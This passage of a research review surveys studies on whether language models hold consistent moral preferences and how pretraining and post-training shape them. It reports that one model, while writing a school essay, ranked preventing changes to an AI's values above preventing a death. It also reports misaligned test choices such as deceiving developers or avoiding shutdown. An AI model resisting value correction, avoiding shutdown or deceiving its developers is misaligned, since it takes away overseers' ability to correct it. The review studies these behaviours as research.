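Wasson and colleagues tested five models on violations of seven moral principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. The model read two one-sentence stories, each violating a different principle, and picked the morally worse one. In one story, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats (physical care). In another, a woman sprays graffiti on the courthouse steps (authority). There were six groups of stories, from most to least severe, and each group had one story per principle, which made 21 pairs. Each pair was presented in both orders, so each model produced 12 sets of 21 choices. The researchers read the probabilities of "1" and "2" from the model's prediction of the first token of its answer, so they didn't need repeated runs.

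They applied three standards to each set. A set fits a *single ordering* if the model favours the higher-ranked violation with probability at least 0.5 in every pair, and fits it *decisively* if that probability is always at least 0.9. A set fits a *mixture* if some distribution over the 5,040 possible orderings reproduces all 21 probabilities.

| Model (12 sets each) | Single ordering | Decisive ordering | Mixture |
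|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Total (60 sets) | 36 | 8 | 13 |

Chance is unlikely to explain the 36 sets that fit a single ordering. There are about 2.1 million ways to decide 21 pairs, and only 5,040 of them contain no circle, so a model that chose at random would fit a single ordering about once in 400 sets.

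But swapping the two stories in every pair changed the ordering, or the circles, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Some of these changes were small, such as fairness and emotional care trading places in one of DeepSeek's comparisons. Llama 4, Gemini and Grok changed much more. In the five cases where one of these three models fitted a single ordering both before and after the swap, at least 17 of its 21 preferences flipped, nearly reversing the ordering.

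Position bias could explain this, though it would produce a clean ordering only if the stories always came in the same sequence. Matching answers to the wrong stories in the swapped runs would have the same effect. The probabilities are public, so other researchers can check.

Wang and colleagues argue that circular preferences are incoherent whether they come from position bias or from inconsistent utilities. This is right if the concern is exploitation, since a series of trades could leave either kind of model worse off. But the cause matters when tracing whose values a model encodes, because a habit of picking the first option isn't an ethical view that anyone passed on.

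### How far the two studies conflict

Chawla and colleagues explain inconsistent choices as a mixture of orderings, but 47 of the 60 sets in the study by Wasson and colleagues don't fit any mixture. The two groups also use "random utility model" differently. Chawla and colleagues use it to mean one set of scores with independent noise, which they reject in favor of the mixture. Wasson and colleagues use it to mean any distribution over orderings, which includes that mixture.

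Each part of the Bradley–Terry mixture amounts to adding random noise to a set of scores and ranking the results, and a coin flip amounts to drawing an ordering at random. Anything the formula can produce therefore passes the mixture test. The formula also covers nearly everything a mixture can produce. *Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling* (2026) cites a theorem by McFadden and Train that, under mild conditions, mixtures of this type can approximate any random utility model as closely as one likes. Adding more orderings to the formula would therefore not let it account for the 47 sets.

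For any three options, a mixture has to satisfy

P(x over y) + P(y over z) + P(z over x) ≤ 2

because each ordering agrees with at most two of the three preferences. A circle with two-to-one majorities just passes, and a circle with nine-to-one majorities fails. (With seven options there are further conditions, so the researchers checked all 5,040 orderings by computer.) A set can also fail without any circle. If a model always picks x over y and always y over z, but is evenly split between x and z, the sum is 2.5. As *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* points out, fitting a single ordering by majority and fitting a mixture are separate properties, and neither implies the other.

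Part of the conflict comes from how strict this test is. Suppose a model picks x over y and y over z 99 percent of the time, and x over z 95 percent of the time. Few people would call it inconsistent, but the probabilities of choosing x over y, y over z and z over x sum to 2.03, which exceeds the limit of 2, so the set fails. At least three of the eight decisive sets failed the mixture test. Studies of people are usually more forgiving. In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, participants made each choice 15 times, and the researchers further tested the percentages that violated the inequality. Probabilities read from a model have no sampling error, so Wasson and colleagues had less reason to be lenient. Still, the distance to the nearest mixture would be more informative than a pass or fail, and their paper doesn't report the numerical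 tolerance they allowed.

Pooling probably matters even more. Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixtures to counts that combine four wordings and two presentation orders. Averaging several mixtures always gives another mixture, and averaging sets of counts that no mixture fits can give a set that one does fit. Some of the orderings attributed to the model could therefore be one ordering per wording. They repeated their transitivity test within each wording and presentation order, but didn't report the number of orderings that way.

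Wasson and colleagues also switched reasoning off, while several models in the other study, including DeepSeek-R1, reason before they answer. Different chains of reasoning could lead to different orderings, and first-token probabilities would not show this. The items differ too, since Moral Machine characters vary in a few attributes, such as age and job, while the seven stories have little in common. It isn't clear in which direction this would change the results.

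Chawla and colleagues showed that a mixture usually predicts choices on unseen pairs at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry ordering, with the largest gains on the Moral Machine and half-lives. The mixture could still be the wrong explanation, even where it predicts better. They mention a rival explanation, that a chooser compares options on several dimensions, but they don't test it. A model might decide between the athlete and the executive by occupation, and between the executive and the old woman by age. Its preferences could then form the same cycle every time, without the model switching between orderings.

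### Rankings that exist only on average

Averaging all 12 sets made the models in the study by Wasson and colleagues look much more orderly. Four of the five averages fitted both a single ordering and a mixture, including the average for Gemini, which had not fitted a mixture in any individual set. The four rankings were nearly identical, and all had physical care first and loyalty last, as did most participants in an earlier study of people.

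The averaged rankings of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok match none of their rankings in the separate sets. Wasson and colleagues say the same of GPT-5.2, but their own results show its averaged ranking in both orders of its fourth group of stories. Someone who saw only the averages would conclude that the four companies' models share a moral hierarchy with each other and with the public, and would miss these mismatches.

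Averaging sets of probabilities that each give an ordering can also produce a cycle. In an example from the paper, one set has probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 for x over y, y over z and x over z, which gives the ordering x, y, z. A second set has 0.2, 0.9 and 0, which gives y, z, x. The averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, so x beats y, y beats z and z beats x.

Averaging over both orders is still a reasonable way to cancel position bias, if that bias is a nuisance. The average then describes a tendency across many prompts, but a user who asks one question gets a single answer that may not follow it. The models may also share a hierarchy because they ranked the severity of the stories instead of the principles behind them. People rated the physical-care stories as worse than the loyalty stories in all six groups.

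### Changing the task or allowing "it depends"

The question of which of two outcomes is better usually comes up while a model is doing a task, and people seldom ask it on its own. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between outcomes both with no task and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. The 50 outcomes included saving a life in various regions, receiving money and stopping the AI's own shutdown.

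The broad order of outcomes was similar across tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, though 60.8 percent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. The sizes of the gaps in utility between outcomes changed more. For the median pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one task as in another when comparing the two most extreme of five tasks. The typical difference between two tasks was a factor of 1.55.

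Some of the changes concern safety. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing a death in six of seven world regions. When writing a vlog script, it did so for two regions, and in the other conditions for none. The model may have been predicting what a student would write, and Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether its preferences changed or only its guess about what the user wanted. Asking the model without a task doesn't settle this, because those results were among the furthest from the rest.

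Forced choices hide another kind of instability. An ordering has to be complete as well as transitive, and a model that must answer "A" or "B" seems to have a complete ordering even if it doesn't. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) also allowed 24 models to answer "equal" or "it depends". The paper studies the *stated–revealed gap*, the mismatch between the values a model endorses in the abstract and the ones it follows in concrete cases. For the stated ranking, models compared 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, directly. For the revealed ranking, they chose between two actions in 3,000 dilemmas, and each choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action. The dilemmas were hypothetical, so Wang and colleagues would count these choices as stated too.

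When models had to pick a side in both the abstract comparisons and the dilemmas, the correlation between the two rankings varied widely. It improved when models could abstain from the abstract comparisons, rising from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that abstaining filters out weak preferences. But when models could also abstain in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because they abstained so often that few choices were left to rank.

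A measured gap of this kind therefore depends heavily on which answers the researcher allows. In the abstract comparisons, models abstained between 48 and 100 percent of the time. "It depends" is often the sensible answer to whether privacy matters more than truthfulness, and a model that gives it may have definite views about particular cases without having a complete ordering of abstract values. Telling models to follow their own stated ranking didn't reliably close the gap, and it made Claude models' choices match the ranking less well.

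### What the evidence allows one to attribute

A single utility function fairly describes a model where its choices stay the same when the wording, order and task change. Choices between very unequal outcomes come closest to meeting this condition, since models rank nuclear war as worse than losing a dollar whatever kind of essay is involved.

No one has yet collected enough evidence to attribute a distribution over orderings to a model. Win rates alone can't identify the orderings. A model that ranks x, y, z half the time and z, y, x the other half picks each option in every pair 50 percent of the time, and so does a model that alternates between y, x, z and z, x, y, or one that chooses at random. The mixture formula identifies particular orderings only by making assumptions about scores and noise. It also draws a new ordering for every comparison. A better test would have a model make several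 comparisons in one conversation and check whether its answers fit one of the supposed orderings.

When a moral choice is close, it is safest to attribute to a model only its answer to a particular question in a particular setting. Researchers can still ask where that answer came from and how many people share it.

Having several orderings isn't necessarily a fault. Wasson and colleagues cite an argument that a model with many users should accommodate several sets of moral commitments, and they suggest a single, decisive ordering for high-stakes work that follows a protocol. Either aim would require the model to choose the same option when the order of the two options is swapped, and most of the models they tested did not.

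## What pretraining text and post-training data each contribute

To learn whether a model's stance on immigration comes from its pretraining text or from the example answers it was later trained on, researchers have to change one of them, keep everything else the same and see whether the stance changes. Comparing finished models from different companies can't identify the source, because those models differ in many ways at once. Several teams have instead run controlled experiments on small open models.

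### How reward training reweights a base model

A *base model* is a model that has gone through pretraining only. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, explain why preference optimisation ideally multiplies a base model's probability of each answer by e^(β × r), where r is the reward score. Training looks for the highest average reward minus a penalty, which is 1/β times the model's distance from the base model (its Kullback–Leibler divergence), and exactly one model solves this problem. Dividing the solution for answer A by the solution for answer B gives

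new odds of A over B = old odds × e^(β × (r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose that a share m of annotators prefer A. A reward model that has learned this exactly will score A above B by ln(m / (1 − m)), so

new odds of A over B = old odds × (m / (1 − m))^β

The base model's odds always affect the trained model's odds. Suppose one base model has 4 to 1 odds of refusing the footbridge push, another has 4 to 1 odds of approving it, and both are trained on the preferences of annotators, 70 percent of whom prefer refusal. With β at 1, the first model will refuse 90 percent of the time and the second 37 percent. With β at 3, the figures are 98 and 76 percent. The refusal rates are closer at the higher setting, but the first model's odds of refusing are still 16 times the second's, as they were before training.

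If the annotators are evenly split, m / (1 − m) equals 1 and each model keeps whatever leaning it had. If β is above 1, training exaggerates the majority's preference. For example, a base model with no leaning, trained on the same 70 percent majority with β at 3, refuses 93 percent of the time.

Supervised fine-tuning instead raises the probability of the example answers directly, usually with no penalty for moving away from the base model. With enough examples, the model therefore gives each answer as often as it appears in them, regardless of which answers were most probable before.

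### Leanings that reward models inherit

Developers usually build a reward model by further training a language model, so r can reflect that model's leanings as well as the annotators' judgments, though the formula doesn't show this. Christian and colleagues tested ten leading reward models for such leanings, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma. Each model scored single-word answers to 54 questions, half of them versions of "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and half asking for the worst thing. The researchers then used word lists from psychology to compare the scores of *agency* words, which concern individual goals ("success", "freedom"), and *communion* words, which concern relationships ("love", "friends").

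The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). They reversed when the question asked for the worst thing instead of the best, as expected if they reflect values. A model that simply gave certain words high scores would do so for both questions. Of five moral themes that the researchers also tested, only care clearly passed this check. Llama-based models ranked authority words higher for both questions, which looks more like a tendency to score those words highly than a value.

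These are relative preferences. In an average top ten for the Llama-based models, 3.67 of the words were about communion and only 2.33 about agency. (The Gemma-based models had five and none.)

Three of the four Gemma-based reward models are also much larger than any of the Llama-based ones, so size could explain the difference. But the underlying language models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, which are close in size, show the same difference in the probabilities they give to agency and communion words, both before and after their makers' post-training.

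They also inverted the reweighting formula. If training turns one model into another, the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities gives the reward that would have produced the change, up to a constant and a scale. Very rare words would dominate this measure, so they weighted each word by its average probability in the two models. On the "greatest thing" question, for a hypothetical training run from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" scored highest of about 85,500 words and word fragments, and "Love" scored second to last, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, and the gap tended to grow with model size. The pairings reuse the same few models from two families, so the 21 results are far from independent.

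Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from the two small models, with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed, and levelled off about a third of the way through without closing. More data narrowed it further, and roughly 100,000 comparisons or more reduced it substantially. However, a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons. The gap between two public reward models was still large after more than 630,000 comparisons, but their training included a term that preserves the underlying model's language abilities, which may have preserved its leanings too.

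The paper calls the effect "surprisingly durable", which is fair for a developer with a modest dataset, but the runs suggest that a company with a million comparisons could largely remove this difference between Llama and Gemma. The runs also don't isolate the effect of the pretraining text, because the two model families differ in design and in how they split text into pieces.

### Changing only the text

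Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, came closest to isolating the effect of pretraining text. They compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), whose training text differed in its discussion of AI. One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus about 1 percent synthetic documents, which showed AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving well for one model and badly for the other.

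Each test question described a dilemma to "an AI assistant" and offered two actions, one of them *misaligned*, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The researchers drew the first group of questions from articles and wrote synthetic documents about the situations in those questions. They drew the second group from textbooks and wrote no synthetic documents about it.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
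|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |

The model improved as much on the textbook questions as on the article questions. The textbook result is more impressive because, for each article question, the model had seen about 2,800 documents in which an AI faced a similar choice and made the right one. It had seen no such documents for the textbook questions. Adding examples of bad AI behavior did not affect the textbook results, so the evidence that text about bad AI makes models worse comes mostly from what happened when the researchers removed such text.

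All four models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by 270,000 comparisons. When a prompt told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples still chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model, 9 percent of the time compared with 34 percent. The model with bad examples also did better than the ordinary model, perhaps because post-training can correct a behaviour more easily when the model represents it clearly. So a leaning in the pretraining text can affect the finished model in the opposite direction from the one expected.

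The post-training was a weak test of whether pretraining's effects last, because its safety examples dealt mainly with misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, and hardly at all with AI systems seeking power. Tice and colleagues had the budget for only one run of each model, so they couldn't measure how much results vary by chance. Still, gaps of 25 points or more across thousands of questions are unlikely to be due to chance.

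The subject of post-training matters as well as its amount. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) first trained Llama 3.1 8B on synthetic text meant to instil compassion, then post-trained it on either general helpfulness or computer code. On English questions about the treatment of animals, the code-trained model scored 32 percentage points higher than the helpfulness-trained one. On questions in other languages it scored 26 points higher, although all the post-training was in English. Training on everyday requests evidently erodes this kind of moral leaning much more than training on code does.

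### Example answers and comparisons

Post-training starts from a model that already makes moral distinctions. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* reports that base models represent care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity separately, and that post-training strengthens some of these distinctions and weakens others. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained four Llama and Qwen base models on different data and tracked their answers during training to find out which part of post-training changes a model's stances. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o label each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

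The choice of example answers made a large difference. WildChat is a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, and Alpaca is a synthetic set of instructions and answers. After SFT on WildChat, the smallest Llama model's share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points. After SFT on Alpaca, it rose by only 1 point, while the share of supportive answers rose by 15. Most of the WildChat change came within the first tenth of training. The models were copying the stances in their training data, where 72 percent of WildChat's examples related to the 11 topics were neutral and 67 percent of Alpaca's were supportive. Both datasets are meant to teach models to follow instructions, and Alpaca's support for so many different causes may reflect general agreeableness more than political views.

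The researchers then applied preference optimisation with two popular comparison datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and concluded that it barely changed the models' stances. This is true of abortion, where support rose by 5 to 11 points depending on the algorithm. It is less true of climate change, where two of the three algorithms raised support by 20 and 27 points, more than Alpaca's effect on immigration.

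The reweighting formula suggests why some stances did not change. In most pairs, the answers annotators chose and rejected took similar stances and differed in tone or length. Such comparisons give no evidence about which stance is better, so m is close to one half and the old odds remain. Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) had already audited HH-RLHF in *Value Imprint*, using a classifier trained on 6,501 hand-labelled examples. Most of the dataset concerned seeking information or sharing knowledge, and justice, rights and well-being were among the rarest themes.

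Bhatia and colleagues checked this explanation by having a larger model write 9,453 pairs of answers, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. The result depended on the algorithm. With *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, choosing the supportive answers raised the small Llama model's support for immigration by 53 points. Choosing the opposing answers moved the model only part of the way to opposition, because it gave few opposing answers to begin with. With PPO, the classic method that uses a separate reward model, support hardly changed in either case. The researchers attribute this to the penalty for moving away from the earlier model, and the stances moved more when they weakened that penalty.

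### When training exaggerates a majority

WildChat and Alpaca differ in many ways besides their stances. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, varied only the mix of opinions. They used American survey questions on which two groups' most common answers differ. The three pairs of groups were Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with at most a high school education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. They reworded half of the questions in 25 ways each and made 11 versions of the training data, in which the answer of the first group in each pair appeared in from 0 to 100 percent of the examples, in steps of 10 percentage points.

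They trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters along five paths: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to a question (eight here), and training reinforces those that score above their average. The earlier stages used evenly split data, so that only the last stage favoured one group.

The *agreement score* is the number of questions on which the model gives the first group's most common answer, divided by the number on which it gives either group's. The *amplification score* is how much further the agreement score is from 50 percent than the share of training examples with the first group's answer was. If 70 percent of the training examples have the Democratic answer, and the trained model gives the Democratic answer on 88 questions and the Republican answer on 12, its agreement score is 88 percent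 and its amplification score is 18 percentage points.

| Training path | Amplification, reworded training questions | Amplification, other questions | Starting models that no final mixture could balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT (twice in the last column) | +15.4 | −5.0 | 0 of 33 |
| SFT, DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 | at most 6 of 33 |
| SFT, GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 | at most 6 of 33 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 | 17 of 33 |
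| SFT, GRPO, DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 | 10 of 33 |

The amplification figures are averages over the three models, three pairs of groups and eight unequal mixtures, and the highest possible average is 25. Paths that ended in SFT or DPO therefore exaggerated the majority by more than half the possible amount on questions the training had covered. On other questions, the models moved towards the majority by less than its share of the examples. Amplification persisted when the researchers added five times as many exam questions to the SFT data, and when they started from models their makers had already post-trained.

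Some of the amplification comes from how Liu and colleagues counted answers. They recorded only the model's most probable answer. A model that copied a 70/30 mixture perfectly, giving the majority's answer a probability of 70 percent on every question, would therefore be recorded as choosing the majority's answer every time, for an agreement score of 1. When they repeated the analysis with full probabilities, they still found amplification, though less of it, especially after SFT. But that analysis compares the model with the two groups' actual survey answers, which are often nearly the same. If 55 percent of one group and 45 percent of the other choose the first of two options, a model that gives that option 70 percent exceeds both groups' shares and again scores 1.

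DPO, at least, does more than reproduce the proportions in its training data. On a scale from 0, where the model spreads its probability evenly over the options, to 1, where it puts everything on one, models trained on evenly split data scored below 0.25 after SFT but about 0.7 after SFT followed by DPO. The reweighting formula predicts strong exaggeration here because the study's DPO setting corresponds to a β of 10. At that value, a 70 percent majority would multiply the odds by about 4,800 if training reached the ideal solution. Training stopped far short of that but moved in the same direction. Whatever the explanation, a user who always receives the most probable answer will see the majority's view more often than it appeared in the training data.

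In another check, Liu and colleagues listed the answer options in reverse order. The effect of the mixture usually reversed too, so more Democratic training data made the models agree less with Democrats. The models had partly learned which option numbers to pick. The study is therefore better evidence of how training treats unequal examples than of how models acquire political opinions.

Amplification also largely disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Their agreement scores then stayed close to the share of each group's answers in the training data. Many current models reason before they answer, so the figures for direct answers may overstate amplification in practice.

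### When balanced data restores balance

A developer might try to correct a model that favours one group by training it further on evenly split data. Liu and colleagues tested this on 11 versions of each base model, with starting preferences that ranged from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. A second round of SFT balanced all of them, as long as between 40 and 60 percent of the new examples were Democratic. SFT makes a model's preferences match the new mixture and largely removes the effect of the old one.

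With DPO, evenly split data left the models close to where they had started, as the formula predicts, because the odds don't change when m is one half. To restore balance, the new data had to favour the other side, by a larger majority when the original preference was stronger.

GRPO has almost nothing to reinforce when a model already gives the same answer eight times out of eight, because all eight answers get nearly the same score. DPO tends to produce models this certain, which may be why a final GRPO stage after DPO failed to restore balance for 17 of the 33 starting models. DPO followed by GRPO also had the lowest amplification, so a developer who looked only at that score would miss how firmly this sequence preserves the model's earlier preferences.

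A model's weights can also retain traces of its earlier training after its answers have changed. Some Llama models first learned to side with Republicans and then, in a later training stage, with Democrats. When the researchers undid half of that later stage's changes to the weights, 59 percent of the answers that matched the Democratic majority flipped back. For models that had favoured Democrats from the start, the same operation flipped 1 percent. Two models can therefore give the same answers in a survey even though one would revert much more easily.

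### Preferences that pass from one model to another

In *distillation*, one model (the student) learns to imitate answers produced by another (the teacher). Developers use it to make small, cheap models from large ones. A student could plausibly pick up its teacher's opinions even from answers unrelated to those opinions. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues in which a teacher instructed to prefer owls generated sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too.

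Liu and colleagues tested for this effect with political, educational and religious opinions. They took pairs of teachers that leaned in opposite directions, had them answer word puzzles, exam questions and maths problems, and trained three smaller models on the answers. Students of opposite teachers differed in the expected direction, but only by 1.5 to 5.6 points in agreement score, or 2 to 9 percent of the teachers' average gap of 62.8 points. A habit of picking certain option numbers could explain the transfer through the word puzzles, whose options were numbered, but not through the maths problems, which had no options.

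Researchers disagree about when such transfer happens. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that it is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) finds that they needn't share a starting point, pretraining text, size or even design. Liu and colleagues found that a Llama teacher influenced Qwen and OLMo students, which supports the second view. It is also unclear how much of what transfers is a preference. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, which tested models that handle images as well as text, the students' representations of images shifted towards cats whether the teacher's preference was for or against them. If moral opinions transfer in the same way, a student might focus on the same topics as its teacher without adopting its views.

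### How the findings fit together

Christian and colleagues emphasise the lasting influence of pretraining, while Bhatia and colleagues conclude that SFT largely sets a model's values. They can both be right, because they tested different stages. Christian and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons, which, judging by the formula, will shift a leaning without erasing it. Bhatia and colleagues began by training models on example answers, which a model copies, and didn't try to measure what pretraining contributed.

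Much of the rest depends on which questions post-training covers. Liu and colleagues found that the opinion mixture changed the models' answers much more on questions covered in training than on others. In Tice and colleagues' study, pretraining had a lasting effect on behaviour that the post-training examples hardly covered. Seawell and colleagues found that compassion survived training on code better than training on everyday requests. I think post-training determines a model's answers to the kinds of moral question it covers, and leanings from pretraining persist mostly where that coverage is thin. An answer about abortion, which chatbot developers have every reason to cover, is then more likely to come from post-training than an answer about an unusual dilemma that nobody thought to include.

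No single experiment has tested this directly. Such an experiment would have to vary the pretraining text and the post-training data together and measure the same stances on covered and uncovered questions. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) points out that this would take too much compute for natural language at any useful scale, and uses an artificial world of simple tasks instead. The models that Tice and colleagues trained are small, yet each took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip.

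### What small open models leave unknown

The models trained in these studies had at most about 8 billion parameters. The largest commercial models are much bigger and get far more post-training, including kinds that Tice and colleagues left out, such as reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Outsiders can't retrain those models and usually can't see their base versions.

The evidence on how the balance changes with model size is mixed. The gap between "Freedom" and "Love" tended to widen in larger Llama and Gemma models, which suggests that a model family's leanings don't fade with scale. But *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that base models match human behaviour better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison, and that the difference has grown with each Qwen generation. The difference is small on average and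 concerns behaviour in general, not just ethics, but its growth suggests that newer post-training changes models more.

Large closed models may also differ from small open ones. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the values that 106 models expressed with those of 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. The large closed models formed tight clusters, while the small open ones were more scattered. Heavier post-training may push the closed models towards the same values, or they may learn from more similar text. Experiments on small open models can show that both causes are possible, but not which one is at work in Claude or GPT.

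### Who makes the training data

Developers decide what goes into the training data, so it isn't a source of values separate from them. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) notes that they can select, filter and reweight the pretraining text, although its size (often trillions of tokens) makes this hard to do precisely. Those who build on someone else's released model often can't see that text, let alone change it, so they inherit the original developer's choices.

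Much of the data also comes from other models. The neutral stances that Llama learned from WildChat were GPT-3.5's, so they reflect OpenAI's post-training at least as much as the opinions of the people chatting with it. The supportive stances came from whatever model generated Alpaca. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, language models wrote the documents on well-behaved AI that made the largest difference, producing about 7.5 million of them to the researchers' specification. The resulting model's preference for good behaviour did come from its pretraining text, but no member of the public wrote that text, and the developers included it to give the model that preference.

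## What marks a developer leaves on its models' values

The best evidence that a model reflects its developer's values comes from comparing how different companies' models describe the same people and judge the same countries.

### Descriptions of political figures

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, asked 19 models about 3,991 public figures, more than half of them politicians or military officers. They first prompted each model with "Tell me about" and the person's name. In a new conversation, they showed the same model its own description, attributed to "someone", and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. They used this indirect method because models often refused to give a moral assessment when asked for one.

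The researchers collected ratings in whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported, which gave 77 model-language combinations and 307,307 ratings. They discarded refusals, descriptions that didn't match Wikipedia and people whom too few models knew, which left 257,417 ratings. GPT-4 labelled each person with political positions, such as support for or opposition to the European Union, so the researchers could average a model's ratings over everyone who shared a position.

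Western models were relatively favourable to figures associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. American models answering in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists higher than Chinese models answering in Chinese did, while the Chinese models rated Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders higher. American models also differed by company. Google's Gemini favoured figures associated with inclusion and sustainability, and xAI's Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty and central authority.

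The language of the prompt also affected the answers. One axis, from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, accounts for 54.7 percent of the variation among the 77 combinations. Answers in English, French and Spanish fall towards the progressive end, and answers in Arabic, Chinese and Russian towards the conservative end. A second axis, which mainly concerns attitudes to China, accounts for 11.3 percent.

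These percentages describe the pattern of the differences, not their size. Buyl and colleagues chart the gaps between groups with confidence intervals, but don't summarize them in a single effect size. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, says in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) that the effects "may be relatively small when considered in isolation", but could matter because so many people use the models.

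Comparing American models in English with Chinese models in Chinese changes both the country and the language. The regional averages also mix the two. The only two models from Arab countries, Jais and Silma, support only Arabic and English, so their averages contain a much larger share of Arabic answers than those of Claude or GPT-4o, which support all six languages. Some of the apparent regional difference may therefore be a difference between languages.

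Comparing American models in English avoids both problems and gives the study's best evidence that individual companies matter. But in that comparison, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models resembled xAI's, while Meta's resembled Google's, and it isn't obvious what values Anthropic and xAI share that Google lacks. Buyl and colleagues also never measured the creators' ideology. They recorded where each company is based and compared the results with what people commonly assume about companies there. They say they did not try to identify causes, so the paper's title claims more than its evidence supports.

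### Before and after post-training

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, studied which stage of training gives rise to national preferences. They tested seven open models from seven companies, each in a base version and a post-trained chat version. The models read short accounts of conflicts between two countries and chose which country had acted more justifiably. In one account, a country shoots down a foreign military aircraft that has entered its airspace.

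The researchers averaged over both orders of the countries and also asked which country had acted *less* justifiably. A model that really favours China should name China in the first question and the other country in the second. They kept the 31 of 79 scenarios in which answers usually reversed this way.

| Chinese model | Siding with China, base version | Siding with China, chat version |
|---|---|---|
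| Qwen 2.5 7B (Alibaba) | 46% | 95% |
| GLM 4 9B (Zhipu) | 19% | 48% |
| Baichuan 2 7B (Baichuan) | 44% | 54% |
| Yi 1.5 9B (01.AI) | 38% | 33% |

(The percentages convert the study's average log-odds for English prompts.)

The three Western models, Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma 4, became less likely to side with China, their odds of doing so falling by a factor of between two and eight. In total, six of the seven models moved towards their developer's side. Bladon and Bent conclude that geopolitical bias comes from post-training.

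The evidence for a general pattern is thin. If each model had moved in a random direction, a split of six to one or more uneven would occur 12.5 percent of the time. Two of the starting points are also doubtful. GLM's base version behaves as if it had already received some post-training, and Mistral's put only 0.04 percent of its probability on the two permitted answers. Without these two, four of five models moved towards their developer's side, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 37.5 percent of the time. A test that also counts the size of each shift gives stronger evidence of a pattern across all seven (p = 0.032), but Qwen's shift is much larger than the others.

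Qwen is the one clear case, but its preference for China depends on how the question is asked. When it had to explain its reasoning in a sentence or two before answering, it chose China in only about 52 percent of 60 answers. Its underlying probabilities still favoured China, but by about 2.3 to 1 instead of 18 to 1.

The two studies also differ on Qwen. In Bladon and Bent's test it was by far the most pro-China of the four Chinese models. Buyl and colleagues, who tested a larger Qwen 2.5, found it more sympathetic to the United States and Europe than other Chinese models were, and suggested that Alibaba wanted to compete on international leaderboards. Both results may be right, since the studies used different tasks, languages and comparison models, but together they don't establish what Alibaba's values are.

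Nor does a developer's nationality predict whom its model will favour. Mistral is a French company, yet its chat model sided with France only about 19 percent of the time in English. In French, the figure was 61 percent. (The English figure is uncertain, because the model put only 9 percent of its probability on the permitted answers.)

Post-training also consists largely of data, so "the humans, not the data" is a misleading summary of the conclusion. Bladon and Bent can't tell whether any company wanted these preferences. Training a model to be more helpful or less offensive might shift its view of China as a side effect.

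### The values that developers write down

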